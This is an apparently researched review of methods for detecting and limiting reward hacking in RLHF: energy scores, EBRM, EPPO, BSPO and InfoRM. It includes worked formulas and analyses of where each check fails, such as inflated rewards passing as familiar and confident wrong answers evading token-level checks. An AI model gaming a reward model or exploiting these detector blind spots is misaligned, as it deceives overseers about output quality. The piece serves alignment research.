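| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.771 |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the reward model much more than unfamiliar prompts. Even random prompts reduced accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues had expected, which suggests that the model judges a summary largely without reference to the post it summarises. Lightly corrupting the responses reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy corruption, confidence fell as well, and the model was better calibrated than on clean text.

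Detection was weak for translations. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of English pairs, 71% of the pairs with translated responses also passed, although a simple language-identification program should separate the two almost perfectly. Detection improved as the share of randomly changed words grew, and the results for translation resembled those for changing about 15% of words. LeVine and colleagues say that random word changes don't represent any real-world shift and that they used them only because the amount is easy to control.

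The experiment also measured whether S could detect altered text, which is different from detecting wrong rewards. The reward model still picked the better summary in nearly two thirds of the pairs with translated responses, and a perfect detector of translation would have flagged these correctly ranked pairs along with the rest. The larger limitation for reward hacking is that none of the test outputs had been optimised against this reward model.

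### Higher rewards count as more familiar

LeVine and colleagues did not examine how S responds to an inflated reward, but their formula is enough to work it out. Take an ordinary pair of responses with rewards of 2 and 1:

S = −log(e² + e¹) = −2.31.

Now replace the first response with a hack that the reward model scores at 8:

S = −log(e⁸ + e¹) = −8.00.

Lower energy is supposed to mean more familiar data, so the hack makes the pair look much more familiar. This would happen with any numbers, because raising either reward lowers S. If m is the higher of the two rewards, S lies between −m − log 2 and −m, so it is roughly the higher reward with its sign reversed. For a single response, which is what a policy usually produces in training, the formula reduces to S = −r.

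This also explains how S could detect corrupted and translated summaries. An AUROC above 0.5 means that the altered pairs tended to have higher energies, and under this formula a higher energy means lower rewards. A policy trained against a reward model produces text that the reward model scores highly, so the gymnastics summary would have low energy and count as some of the most familiar text.

Combining S with a reward threshold makes matters worse, because the check flags moderately high rewards and lets the highest ones through. Suppose a developer flags a response if its reward is above 2 and the energy of its pair is above −4. If the other response in the pair is ordinary and scores 1, a response with a reward of 3 has an energy of −3.13, and the check flags it. A response with a reward of 8 has an energy of −8.00 and passes. If the developer instead subtracts λS from the reward as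 a penalty, a single response with reward r ends up with r + λr. With λ at 0.1, the hack's reward rises from 8 to 8.8.

A developer could instead flag unusually low energies, but that would amount to flagging unusually high rewards, and the energy would add nothing.

The score also fails on familiar text that people disliked. Labellers rejected half of the responses in the reward model's training pairs, and these are as familiar as the preferred ones. If two poor responses from the training data receive −3 and −4, then S is 2.69, and the pair looks less familiar than the ordinary pair at −2.31.

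The arbitrary offset in the rewards causes a separate problem. Adding 5 to both rewards in the ordinary pair leaves its Bradley-Terry loss at 0.31 but moves S from −2.31 to −7.31. An offset that is the same for every prompt does no harm, because a cut-off set on known data shifts by the same amount. But if the offset varies between prompts, two prompts with the same difference in reward between their responses can fall on opposite sides of any cut-off between −2.31 and −7.31.

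The revised argument that training lowers the energy of familiar data carries over only in part. Treat the two rewards as free numbers and let p be the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice. One small training step of size η raises the preferred reward by η(1 − p) and lowers the other by the same amount, so the energy changes by

−η(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The energy falls if the model already ranked the pair correctly and rises if it ranked the pair wrongly. Training therefore lowers the energy of many familiar pairs by raising the reward of the better response, but nothing in the loss prevents an unfamiliar response from having an even higher reward.

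Liu and colleagues' second method would fix the offset. They continued training the classifier with two extra penalties, one on familiar images with energies above a margin and one on outliers with energies below another. The outliers came from a large collection of web images. The share of unfamiliar images accepted by the CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. A reward model could be trained with the same penalties, but since S contains only rewards, raising the energy of unfamiliar pairs means lowering their rewards. That might make the reward model usefully cautious, but it wouldn't provide a second measure to check the reward against. The training would also need outliers that resemble the hacks.

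### Sending outliers to a labeller

The workshop paper *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues, 2025) uses an energy score for unfamiliarity to select examples that the reward model may have misjudged. The method sends these examples to an oracle, a trusted source of judgements, then updates both the reward model and the policy with the answers and repeats.

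This is a sensible use for an imperfect detector, because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary judgement. Missing a hack is worse, since the reward model keeps scoring it too highly and the policy keeps learning from that error.

Whether the method catches hacks depends on how it computes the energy, which Srivastava and colleagues describe only as an "energy-based out-of-distribution (OOD) scoring mechanism". If it uses the formula from Scale AI, the objection about high rewards fully applies. The oracle would mostly receive responses to which the reward model had already given low rewards, and a response with an inflated reward would be among the last sent to it. If the energy is computed from something other than the rewards, such as a model fitted to the network's internal representation, the objection might not apply.

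The abstract in one workshop listing claims better text generation on the MT-Bench benchmark, and the abstract in another claims it on the LM Eval Harness. Both also claim that the reward model does better on RewardBench, which tests how well a reward model ranks a fixed set of response pairs with known preferences, but neither gives a number. Ranking these pairs better doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model has fewer flaws for a policy to exploit.

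### A distribution over rewards

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, use energy in a different way. Their Energy-Based Reward Model (EBRM) is a small network that sits on top of an existing reward model and revises its scores. The existing model turns a prompt and response into an embedding e, a list of 512 numbers in the smallest version, and computes a reward from it. The added network takes the embedding and a candidate reward r and returns a number f(e, r), which should be high if r is a plausible reward for that embedding. The energy is −f(e, r), and the probability of a reward given the embedding is

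p(r | e) = exp(f(e, r)) / Z(e),

where Z(e) is the integral of exp(f(e, r)) over all possible rewards.

Training this network requires examples of embeddings with numerical rewards, but labellers supply only preferences. Lochab and Zhang therefore use the existing model's rewards as labels. They first discard every pair in which the existing model gives a higher reward to the response the labeller rejected, which removes about 25% of the data.

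Computing Z(e) is awkward, so they train the network by contrast. For each example with reward r_i, they create one "positive" by adding a little random noise to r_i, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. They then draw 768 "negatives" from a wider normal distribution around r_i, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The network has to pick out the positive from the 769 candidates. The loss is

−average of log [w(r⁽⁰⁾) / Σ w(r⁽ᵐ⁾)], with w(r) = exp(f(e, r)) / p_N(r),

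where r⁽⁰⁾ is the positive, the sum runs over all 769 candidates, and p_N is the density of the wider distribution. Dividing by p_N corrects for the fact that the draws cluster around r_i. The noise on the positive tells the network that the label may be slightly wrong.

To score a new response, EBRM searches for the reward r that maximizes f(e, r). The search starts at the original reward if that lies between −2 and 2, and otherwise at a random point in that range. It then takes up to 50 gradient ascent steps on f, cutting the step size to a tenth whenever a step doesn't increase f, and returns the reward with the highest f it found.

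In one example, the prompt asks for a speech on why one gender is superior to the other, with scientific evidence. The original reward model gave 7.10 to a response that declined and 10.59 to one that wrote the speech. EBRM reversed the order, giving them 6.46 and 0.49. Both of its searches started between −2 and 2, so the starting range alone can't explain the speech's low score.

It is less clear why the search should change a reward at all. In Lochab and Zhang's notation, the original reward is a fixed linear function of the same embedding that EBRM uses, so the embedding determines the label exactly. A perfectly trained f would therefore peak at the original reward, and the search would climb back to 10.59 within 50 steps from anywhere in the starting range. A linear function can't give very different rewards to nearly identical embeddings, which conflicts with Lochab and Zhang's explanation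 that the network learns uncertainty from similar embeddings with varied rewards. The corrections must come from the small network's errors in reproducing the original reward. These errors can be useful, since a simpler function may ignore quirks that the original model learned, but nothing in the loss makes them occur where the original reward is wrong.

The widths of the distributions also suggest an imperfect fit. With a perfect fit, the variance of p(r | e) would equal the variance of the noise added to the positives, which is 0.1 × 3.5² = 1.2. On one subset from each RewardBench category, the average variance was 1.2 for difficult chat, 1.6 for reasoning, 1.9 for safety and 3.1 for ordinary chat. Lochab and Zhang interpret the large variance for ordinary chat as a sign that people's preferences there are ambiguous.

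### Benchmark scores and training runs

Lochab and Zhang tested EBRM on RewardBench and on the Reward Model Benchmark (RMB), which covers harmlessness and helpfulness. Half of the RMB score comes from pairs of responses and half from lists in which the model must rank the best response above all the others. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Original reward model | RMB, original | RMB, EBRM | RewardBench, original | RewardBench, EBRM |
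|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 44 million parameters | 42.66 | 45.98 | 55.10 | 56.16 |
| Pythia, 1.3 billion | 38.77 | 41.12 | 58.18 | 59.13 |
| Pythia, 2.6 billion | 40.13 | 42.63 | 57.02 | 58.22 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 66.69 | 66.86 | 93.14 | 93.43 |

EBRM seems to help weak reward models a little and strong ones hardly at all. The largest gain was on harmlessness pairs, where accuracy with the smallest model rose from 52.1% to 58.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so the original model was barely better than chance and had little accuracy to lose. On ordinary chat, the one RewardBench category where the smallest model did well, EBRM lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 78.2%. With Skywork, the only strong reward model in the test, the average gains were 0.2 and 0.3 points.

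The reinforcement learning experiment is closer to reward hacking. Lochab and Zhang trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 steps of PPO against the smallest reward model, and measured true quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They compared EBRM with the unmodified reward model and with three ways of combining several reward models. The gold reward eventually fell with every method, but with EBRM it reached a higher peak and began to fall later. The methods differed much less at the highest KL coefficient, 0.1. Discarding the misranked pairs helped at low KL coefficients but made little difference at 0.1.

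Hacking was delayed in these runs, but the cause is unclear. Any method that shrinks extreme rewards limits what a policy can gain from an extreme error. EBRM ignores the original reward as a starting point when it lies outside the range from −2 to 2. That would apply to about 40% of the original model's rewards if they were normally distributed with the reported mean of 0.62 and standard deviation of 2.31. Capping the rewards might have produced some of the same delay with almost no extra computation, but the experiment didn't test this. EBRM took 42.5 seconds to score the RewardBench test set, compared with 21.9 seconds for the original model and 64.6 for three separate models.

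### An energy that ignores how familiar the embedding is

Although EBRM contains a density model, it models the density of the reward given the embedding. The probability of seeing an embedding and a reward together is

p(e, r) = p(e) × p(r | e),

and a density check on outputs needs the first factor, p(e), which EBRM never estimates. For each embedding, Z(e) makes the probabilities of the possible rewards add up to one. The total is one for an embedding from the middle of the training data and one for an embedding unlike anything in it.

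The peak height of f can't be used to measure familiarity either. Adding any function g(e) to f(e, r) multiplies every w in the training loss for that example by the same factor, exp(g(e)), which cancels. It also doesn't change which reward maximizes f. A network whose peak is 3 for ordinary answers and 50 for gibberish could therefore have the same loss and return the same rewards as one with those peaks exchanged. The score from Scale AI has the same problem, except that its arbitrary offset is in the rewards rather than in f.

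EBRM can lower the reward of a hack, but it can't show that the hack is unfamiliar. A large change in score shows only that two functions of the same embedding give different results. The difference could be worth reviewing, especially if it is largest where the training data were thin, but Lochab and Zhang did not test it as a detector.

The width of p(r | e) is a more plausible indicator of familiarity, since g(e) cancels there too. However, the network trains only on embeddings from the preference data, so nothing teaches it to produce a wider distribution for unfamiliar inputs. Its behaviour on a new kind of hack is an extrapolation, just as the original reward is. To add a density check to EBRM, a developer would have to fit a separate model to the embeddings.

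### Energy loss in the policy's last layer

"Energy" has an unrelated meaning in work by Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. They look inside the policy instead of the reward model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers, called a hidden state, into another. The energy of a hidden state is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The energy loss of a layer is

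ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁,

averaged over the tokens of the response. If the hidden state going into a layer is (3, −2, 1) and the one coming out is (1, −1, 0.5), the energy falls from 6 to 2.5 and the loss is 3.5. This energy is a measure of size, and exp(−energy) has no meaning as a density.

Miao and colleagues found that energy loss in the last layer rose during reinforcement learning in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked GPT-4 to identify hacked responses using a list of known habits, such as excessive caution and redundancy, and report that people agreed with it over 95% of the time. Energy loss rose more in the hacked responses than in the normal ones, mostly because the hidden states leaving the last layer became smaller.

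Their training method, energy loss-aware PPO (EPPO), subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r − η × |ΔE of the starting model − ΔE of the policy|,

where η sets the strength and both models respond to the same prompt. The starting model therefore serves as the reference, as it does for the KL penalty, but the comparison is between two sizes instead of two probabilities. A policy can change its wording a great deal without paying this penalty, provided that its last layer shrinks the hidden states by about as much as before.

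The table gives results for Llama3-8B, with GPT-4 choosing between EPPO's responses and those of another method. Each entry gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for EPPO.

| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 76 / 17 / 7 | 78 / 12 / 10 | 68 / 20 / 12 | 66 / 21 / 13 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 59 / 30 / 11 | 46 / 33 / 21 | 51 / 29 / 20 | 57 / 25 / 18 |
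| PPO with a length penalty | 69 / 22 / 9 | 52 / 30 / 18 | 58 / 26 / 16 | 46 / 32 / 22 |

EPPO also beat the KL penalty on most tests with the other three models, though with Mistral-7B on harmlessness it won only 36% of comparisons and lost 34%. During training, the win rate of unpenalised PPO rose and then fell sharply. The KL penalty prevented the fall but also limited the gain, while EPPO reached a higher win rate and kept it.

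The theory behind energy loss is weaker than these results. Miao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much information a response carries about its prompt:

I(X; Y) ≤ average of (ΔE + α)² / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²),

where σ is a positive constant and α is the average energy of the outgoing hidden states minus that of the incoming ones. They infer that a rising energy loss lowers the limit, so that responses become less relevant to their prompts. They restrict this inference to energy losses below −α and leave the effect of larger ones as an open question. But as they define α, −α is simply the average energy loss. The average of (ΔE + α)² is therefore the variance of the energy loss, and an equal increase for every response would leave the limit unchanged. An unusually large energy loss, the supposed mark of a hack, lies above the average, where the inference doesn't apply.

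Their direct measurements give better support. They estimated relevance by how much harder a response was to predict without its context, and found that responses with excessive energy loss were less relevant. A hack that stays on topic, such as a relevant answer padded to score higher on a reward model biased towards length, might not show excessive energy loss.

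## A language model of the reward data as the check

The responses in a reward model's training pairs are the most direct reference for a density check, but giving a new response a probability requires a model fitted to them. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Juntao Dai and colleagues fit a language model to those responses and use it during policy training. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), treats a response as unfamiliar if this language model gives even one of its tokens a very low probability in context.

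### Two heads on one network

A reward model usually starts life as a language model. The developer removes the last layer, or "head", which gives a probability for every possible next token, and replaces it with a head that outputs a single number. Dai and colleagues keep the old head and add the new one beside it. In the resulting network, ScoreLM, the score head gives the reward R(x, y), and the language head gives b(a | s), the probability that token a comes next in the reward data when s is the prompt plus the response so far. Training minimises

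L = −average of log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)) − α × average of log b(a | s).

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is the usual language-modeling loss. The weight α was 0.01. At three network sizes, the score head predicted held-out preferences about as well as a standard reward model did.

Sharing one network means the check takes little extra compute, since a single pass produces both numbers. It also makes the check less independent of the score, because a strange text that disturbs the shared layers can distort both. The language head also starts with what it learned in pretraining, and light training on the preference data may not remove much of that. If so, b remains partly a model of general text, and a limerick could pass the check even if no labeller ever compared one.

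### A threshold in place of zero

A token is supported if b(a | s) is above zero, and a response is supported if all its tokens are. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so this definition rules out nothing. In practice, BSPO therefore uses a threshold of 0.0001, which corresponds to a surprisal of 9.2 nats.

This test depends only on the least likely token, so it differs greatly from adding up or averaging log-probabilities. It flags an answer for a single token below the threshold, whereas an average would dilute a short burst of gibberish. But it would pass a 300-token response in which every token has a probability of 0.0002. The total log-probability of that response would be −2,555 nats, compared with about −900 for ordinary prose of the same length at 3 nats per token.

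The threshold also ignores how many good continuations there are. No more than 10,000 tokens can have a probability of 0.0001 or more at any one position, and usually far fewer do. Where a great many continuations are reasonable, as at the start of a surname, a good choice can fall below the threshold. The test also has only a lower limit, so it never flags text for being too predictable, as a test based on typical sets would.

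### The lowest value for an unsupported token

Reinforcement learning can treat each token as an action. Let Q(s, a) be the reward that the policy can expect if it writes token a after s and then continues as usual. The standard Bellman equation relates this value to the values of the tokens that might follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is s with a added, a′ is the policy's next token, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The reward model scores only complete responses, so r is zero until the last token.

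BSPO keeps this equation for supported tokens. For an unsupported token, it sets

Q(s, a) = Q_min = r_min / (1 − γ),

where r_min is the lowest possible reward. A high final score can then no longer make an unsupported token look worthwhile. Supported tokens lose value too if they tend to lead to unsupported ones, so the policy has a reason to steer away early.

Dai and colleagues train a value network V(s), which estimates the expected reward from a partial response. Its target is −15 immediately after an unsupported token and the ordinary target everywhere else. They then train the policy with PPO and keep the KL penalty alongside the new rule.

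PPO updates each token according to its advantage, which measures how much better things went than the value network expected. The published pseudocode calculates it as

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …, with δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

where λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the calculation looks. This weakens the penalty considerably. Suppose γ is close to 1, the final reward is 3 and the value network expects 3 everywhere except after the unsupported token, where it expects −15. The value drops by 18 at the unsupported token and rises by 18 at the next one, so the unsupported token's advantage is −18 × (1 − λ). With λ at 0, the penalty has its full force. With λ at 0.95, a common choice, the advantage is only −0.9, and with λ at 1 it is zero. Meanwhile the following token gets an advantage of about +18, whatever it is. The team's tables of settings don't list λ,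 though the penalty evidently had some force in their runs, because unsupported tokens stayed rare.

### Proofs about the proxy reward

Dai and colleagues prove that applying the modified equation repeatedly leads to the same set of values from any starting guess. In that set, each unsupported token has the value Q_min, and each supported token has a value between Q_min and its ordinary value. A policy that always picks the highest-valued token will therefore use only supported tokens, except possibly when there are ties. Once it does, the values of supported tokens equal their ordinary values, so the penalty no longer distorts the choice among them. Each further round of improvement then raises the policy's expected reward until the policy is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

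The proofs assume exact values, exact knowledge of which tokens are supported, at least one supported token at every point the policy can reach, and a full switch to the best token in every round. PPO instead takes small steps using estimates.

The more important limitation is that these proofs use the proxy reward. The best supported policy maximizes proxy reward over supported responses, so if the reward model overrates some of them, the policy will favor those. The chi-squared bounds include a term for the reward model's error, but the BSPO theorems don't, so they apply to true quality only if the reward model is accurate on every response whose tokens are all supported.

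### Does an unsupported token predict a wrong preference?

Dai and colleagues tested that premise. They collected the responses a policy produced during ordinary PPO training, paired them with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and used a gold reward model to label the better response in each pair. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs for supported responses and 58.10% for unsupported ones. The first figure is comparable to the proxy's accuracy on test data. Two more runs with different random seeds gave 71.56% versus 62.25% and 74.81% versus 59.01%. The share of unsupported responses grew as training continued.

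The difference is real in all three runs, but it is a weak detector of wrong preferences. If half the responses were unsupported, flagging them would catch 63% of the proxy's mistakes, but 58% of the flags would fall on pairs the proxy had ranked correctly.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the unsupported tokens. Unsupported responses are more common late in training, when the policy has drifted and the proxy may have become less accurate on all of the policy's responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that as an ordinarily trained policy for summarizing Reddit posts moved away from its starting model, the proxy's agreement with the gold model on pairs of the policy's own summaries fell towards 50%.

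Suppose accuracy is 80% early in a run and 55% late, for both supported and unsupported responses. If 80% of the supported responses come from the early part and 80% of the unsupported ones come from the late part, the two groups will have accuracies of 75% and 60%. These are close to the measured figures, even though support makes no difference in this example. Comparing the two groups within a single checkpoint would show whether support makes a difference, but the reported percentages average over the run.

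Comparing the policy's responses with the initial model's adds to the problem. Late in training, the proxy will probably score the policy's response higher in almost every pair, since the policy has been trained to raise that score. The proxy's accuracy is then close to the share of pairs in which the gold model also scores the policy's response higher. Any fall in the policy's quality, whatever its cause, would look like a fall in the proxy's accuracy.

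### Training with the check

For their main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained a gold model, based on Llama3-8B, on 57,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses from many language models. They used the gold model to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those examples. The policy was Alpaca-7B. They compared BSPO with PPO (with and without a KL penalty), two ways of combining an ensemble of four reward models, and constrained PPO, which tries to hold the proxy reward at the level where trial runs began to overoptimise.

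With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward kept rising and ended highest, while most other methods overoptimised. Constrained PPO held the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing.

BSPO also moved further from the starting model than the KL-penalised runs could, and its gold reward did not fall. This supports the argument that the KL penalty measures distance from the wrong reference point. The reward data came largely from models other than the starting model, Alpaca-7B, so a response could be unlike Alpaca-7B's output and still resemble the reward data.

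The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low under BSPO and rose sharply in the runs that overoptimised. BSPO trains the policy to avoid such tokens, so a low count would be expected even if its responses were no easier to judge. In the other runs, longer responses would have raised the count even if the rate per token had stayed the same.

The ranking held when the 1.1-billion-parameter proxy was trained on data with 15% label noise, though every method did worse. It also held on AlpacaFarm, a smaller dataset, where BSPO was the only one of three methods whose gold reward kept rising.

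In a more realistic test, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback's own preferences and used GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table shows the share of comparisons each method won against the initial model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest reward | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO was the only method that improved between the two checkpoints, but the margins were modest and the test did not include the KL-penalty baseline.

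BSPO has two settings of its own, the value given to unsupported tokens and the threshold for counting a token as supported. The value hardly mattered. With a minimum reward of −10, the curves looked similar for values of −10, −15, −20 and −25. The threshold mattered more, and BSPO worked well with thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.000001. It improved more slowly at 0.001, which probably excluded too many good tokens, and at 0.0000001, which probably allowed too many strange ones. The hundredfold range that worked well is fairly wide, but a developer without a gold model would have trouble telling whether a threshold lies inside it.

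### One unlucky token in a long answer

A test that fails a response for a single token becomes stricter as responses get longer. If each token of a perfectly good answer has a chance q of being unsupported, independently of the others, then the chance that the test flags an answer of N tokens is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Tokens in the answer | Flagged when q = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 3% |
| 100 | 10% |
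| 300 | 26% |
| 512 | 40% |

For the check to flag only 1% of good 300-token answers, q would have to be about 1 in 30,000. Sampling makes that difficult, because a policy that draws tokens at random will sometimes draw rare ones. Dai and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes rare tokens more frequent than the policy's probabilities imply.

A developer reviewing finished outputs could allow for length by counting unsupported tokens. If q is 1 in 1,000, flagging a 300-token answer only when it contains at least two would reduce the false alarm rate from 26% to about 4%, but a hack that depends on a single unsupported token would pass.

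In training, the same effect acts as a hidden penalty on length. Suppose a good answer earns 3 points and an unsupported token has a value of −15. With exact values, γ close to 1 and q at 1 in 1,000, a 30-token answer is worth 0.97 × 3 − 0.03 × 15, or about 2.5 points. A 300-token answer is worth 0.74 × 3 − 0.26 × 15, or about −1.7. The policy can avoid the loss by writing less or by choosing more predictable words.

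This may explain part of BSPO's success. Under plain PPO and one of the ensembles, responses grew almost to the maximum length, a common result of a reward model's bias towards long answers. BSPO's responses stayed moderate in length, although the method doesn't explicitly control length. Dai and colleagues attribute this to better handling of biases in general, but chance flags would also discourage long responses. Comparing BSPO with PPO plus an ordinary length penalty could separate the two explanations, but their baselines don't include such a penalty.

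### Mixed results from another team

Ono and colleagues later compared BSPO with their own method, SignCert-PO, which gives less weight to a response if a small change to the reward model would move the response's score from one side of the group average to the other. They found no public code for BSPO, so they wrote their own version. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. Dr.GRPO is the standard training method that SignCert-PO builds on.

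| Task and policy | Starting model | Dr.GRPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

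BSPO gave the best result of any method for one of the smaller summarisers and nearly doubled Dr.GRPO's win rate for the other. It did much worse than Dr.GRPO with the two larger summarisers. On AlpacaFarm it did slightly better than Dr.GRPO, but both left the policy worse than it started. When another language model, Gemma-3-27B, judged Pythia 1B's summaries, BSPO still beat Dr.GRPO, by 21.9% to 13.3%.

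These results are evidence against the claim that BSPO generally prevents overoptimisation, but they are not a clean replication. The BSPO figures in the last four rows come from single runs, and a team testing a competitor's method from its written description may miss details that matter. But Ono and colleagues also chose the BSPO threshold by its gold win rate, which gave the method an advantage that a real developer wouldn't have.

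The source of the reward data may explain some of the disappointing results. Ono and colleagues trained each proxy on pairs of responses sampled from the starting model, so a language model of the reward data would closely resemble the starting model. BSPO then loses its main advantage over the KL penalty, which is identifying familiar responses that the starting model seldom writes. Dr.GRPO was already doing well with the larger summarisers, so there was probably less hacking to prevent, and blocking useful changes would have done more harm. Length can't have been the main difficulty, because responses were limited to 53 or 63 tokens.

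BSPO was also slower than Dr.GRPO. A training step took 9.92 seconds rather than 7.54 with Pythia 1B, and 13.37 rather than 10.67 with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Dai and colleagues call the overhead negligible compared with PPO, which, unlike Dr.GRPO, already trains a value network. A developer who downloads a finished reward model faces a larger obstacle, since fitting the language head requires the preference data, which the model's owner may not release.

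### Ordinary tokens in a wrong answer

A token-level test can catch only hacks that contain a very unlikely token. It would probably catch the gymnastics summary. But suppose a policy answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. If the reward data contain ordinary writing about Australia, the probability of that token will be far above the threshold, and so will the probability of every token in a confident explanation of the wrong answer. The test would also miss a medical answer that recommends 50 milligrams instead of 5, since any digit is plausible after a drug's name and a verb like "take".

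In principle, b can respond to meaning, because each probability depends on all the preceding text. But the test flags a contradiction between the first and last paragraphs of an answer only if the contradiction makes some token extremely unlikely. A model of under 3 billion parameters will often fail to detect the contradiction, and even a good model may give the contradicting token a probability of 1%, a hundred times the threshold.

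Context can also make strange text look normal. If an English answer switches into French, the first French word may be unlikely, but the words after it are likely, given that the text is now French. An answer padded with repeated sentences passes the check for the same reason, even if the reward data contain nothing like it.

The test has a different problem with prompts unlike those in the preference pairs. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward data may contain no suitable response to them. The language head will still produce probabilities for such prompts, but these are extrapolations, as are the rewards they are supposed to check. The team cites the experiments in which image models gave high likelihoods to house numbers as a reason to distrust other measures of uncertainty, but the same doubt applies to the language head because it is also a likelihood model.

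## Outliers in a reward model's latent space

A response can be unusual as a whole even if every token in it is ordinary, and a check that looks for a single unlikely token will miss such a response. A reward model condenses the whole response into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, before computing the score. The space of all such lists is the model's latent space. If hacked responses fall in an unusual part of that space, a developer can detect them by their distance from normal ones.

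The approach comes from image classification. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) fits a Gaussian to a classifier's internal features for each class of training image. A new image's score is based on its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The method assumes that the features of each class are Gaussian, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains. The evidence for this assumption was that picking the class with the nearest Gaussian worked about as well as the classifier's usual output, or better. That shows the Gaussians are in roughly the right places, but an outlier test also needs their tails to be accurate.

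### A code that keeps only what predicts preference

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model whose latent space should make hacks stand out. It uses the information bottleneck, a principle for learning a compressed code that keeps what helps with one prediction and drops the rest. Let X be the text, Y the labeller's choice and S the code. Training aims to maximise

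I(S; Y) − β·I(X; S | Y),

where I is mutual information, the number of nats by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term measures how well the code predicts the labeller's choice. It can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the label records only which of two responses won. The second term measures what else the code reveals about the text, and β sets the price of each nat.

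Neither term is easy to compute for text, so the team trains on a bound. An encoder, which is a language model with an extra output layer, gives each response a mean m and a variance v in every dimension of the code. The model draws a code s from that normal distribution, and a small network turns s into a reward r. The loss is

L = −average of log σ(r_w − r_l) + β × average of [KL(p(s | w) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(p(s | l) ‖ N(0, I))],

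where w is the preferred response, l is the rejected one and N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian. The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second charges for every dimension in which the code departs from pure noise, and for one dimension the charge before multiplying by β is

½ × (m² + v − 1 − log v).

A dimension that does not depend on the text has m = 0 and v = 1 and incurs no penalty. A dimension that encodes some feature sharply, with m = 2 and v = 0.01, incurs a penalty of 3.8 nats. With β at 0.1, the value that worked best, this adds 0.38 to the loss. A pair in which the preferred response leads by one point has a Bradley-Terry loss of only 0.31, so a feature must improve predictions considerably to be worth including.

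InfoRM's objective favours removing details that don't help predict the labels, but a detail can help predict the labels without making an answer better. If labellers favoured long answers, length helps predict their choices, and the objective doesn't favour removing it unless other features already make the same predictions. Yet policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained against a standard reward model. The bottleneck may have removed length because it predicted the labels only weakly, in which case a misleading feature that predicts them strongly could survive.

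In their 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues tested the reward model in simulation, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among labellers. Late in training, the gold reward fell with a standard reward model but kept rising with InfoRM. The proxy reward kept rising with both.

In their 2025 extension, Miao and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model on fixed sets of response pairs, using four base language models. On held-out pairs from the training datasets, the two kinds had nearly the same accuracy, except that InfoRM was 2.4 points more accurate on harmlessness with Llama3-8B. On four benchmarks from other sources, InfoRM was always more accurate, by 0.4 to 6.2 points.

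### The first outlier measure

The 2024 paper measured outliers with a Cluster Separation Index. The index groups the trained policy's responses into clusters in latent space, measures the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response by the starting model, and adds up these distances, weighted by cluster size. If 90 responses form a cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest starting-model response, and 10 form another whose centre is 8 away, the index is 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125.

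For a policy trained against a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts and stayed high. Based on this jump, Miao and colleagues proposed stopping training when the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. The rule suits sudden collapses, but it would never stop a run whose index rose by the same amount at every evaluation.

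The index grows with the number of responses, so it has no natural scale. It can also miss isolated outliers, because the clustering algorithm gives them all the same "noise" label and the published pseudocode treats that label as one more cluster. Two outliers on opposite sides of the normal responses would then form a cluster centred among the normal ones.

### From a distance to a p-value

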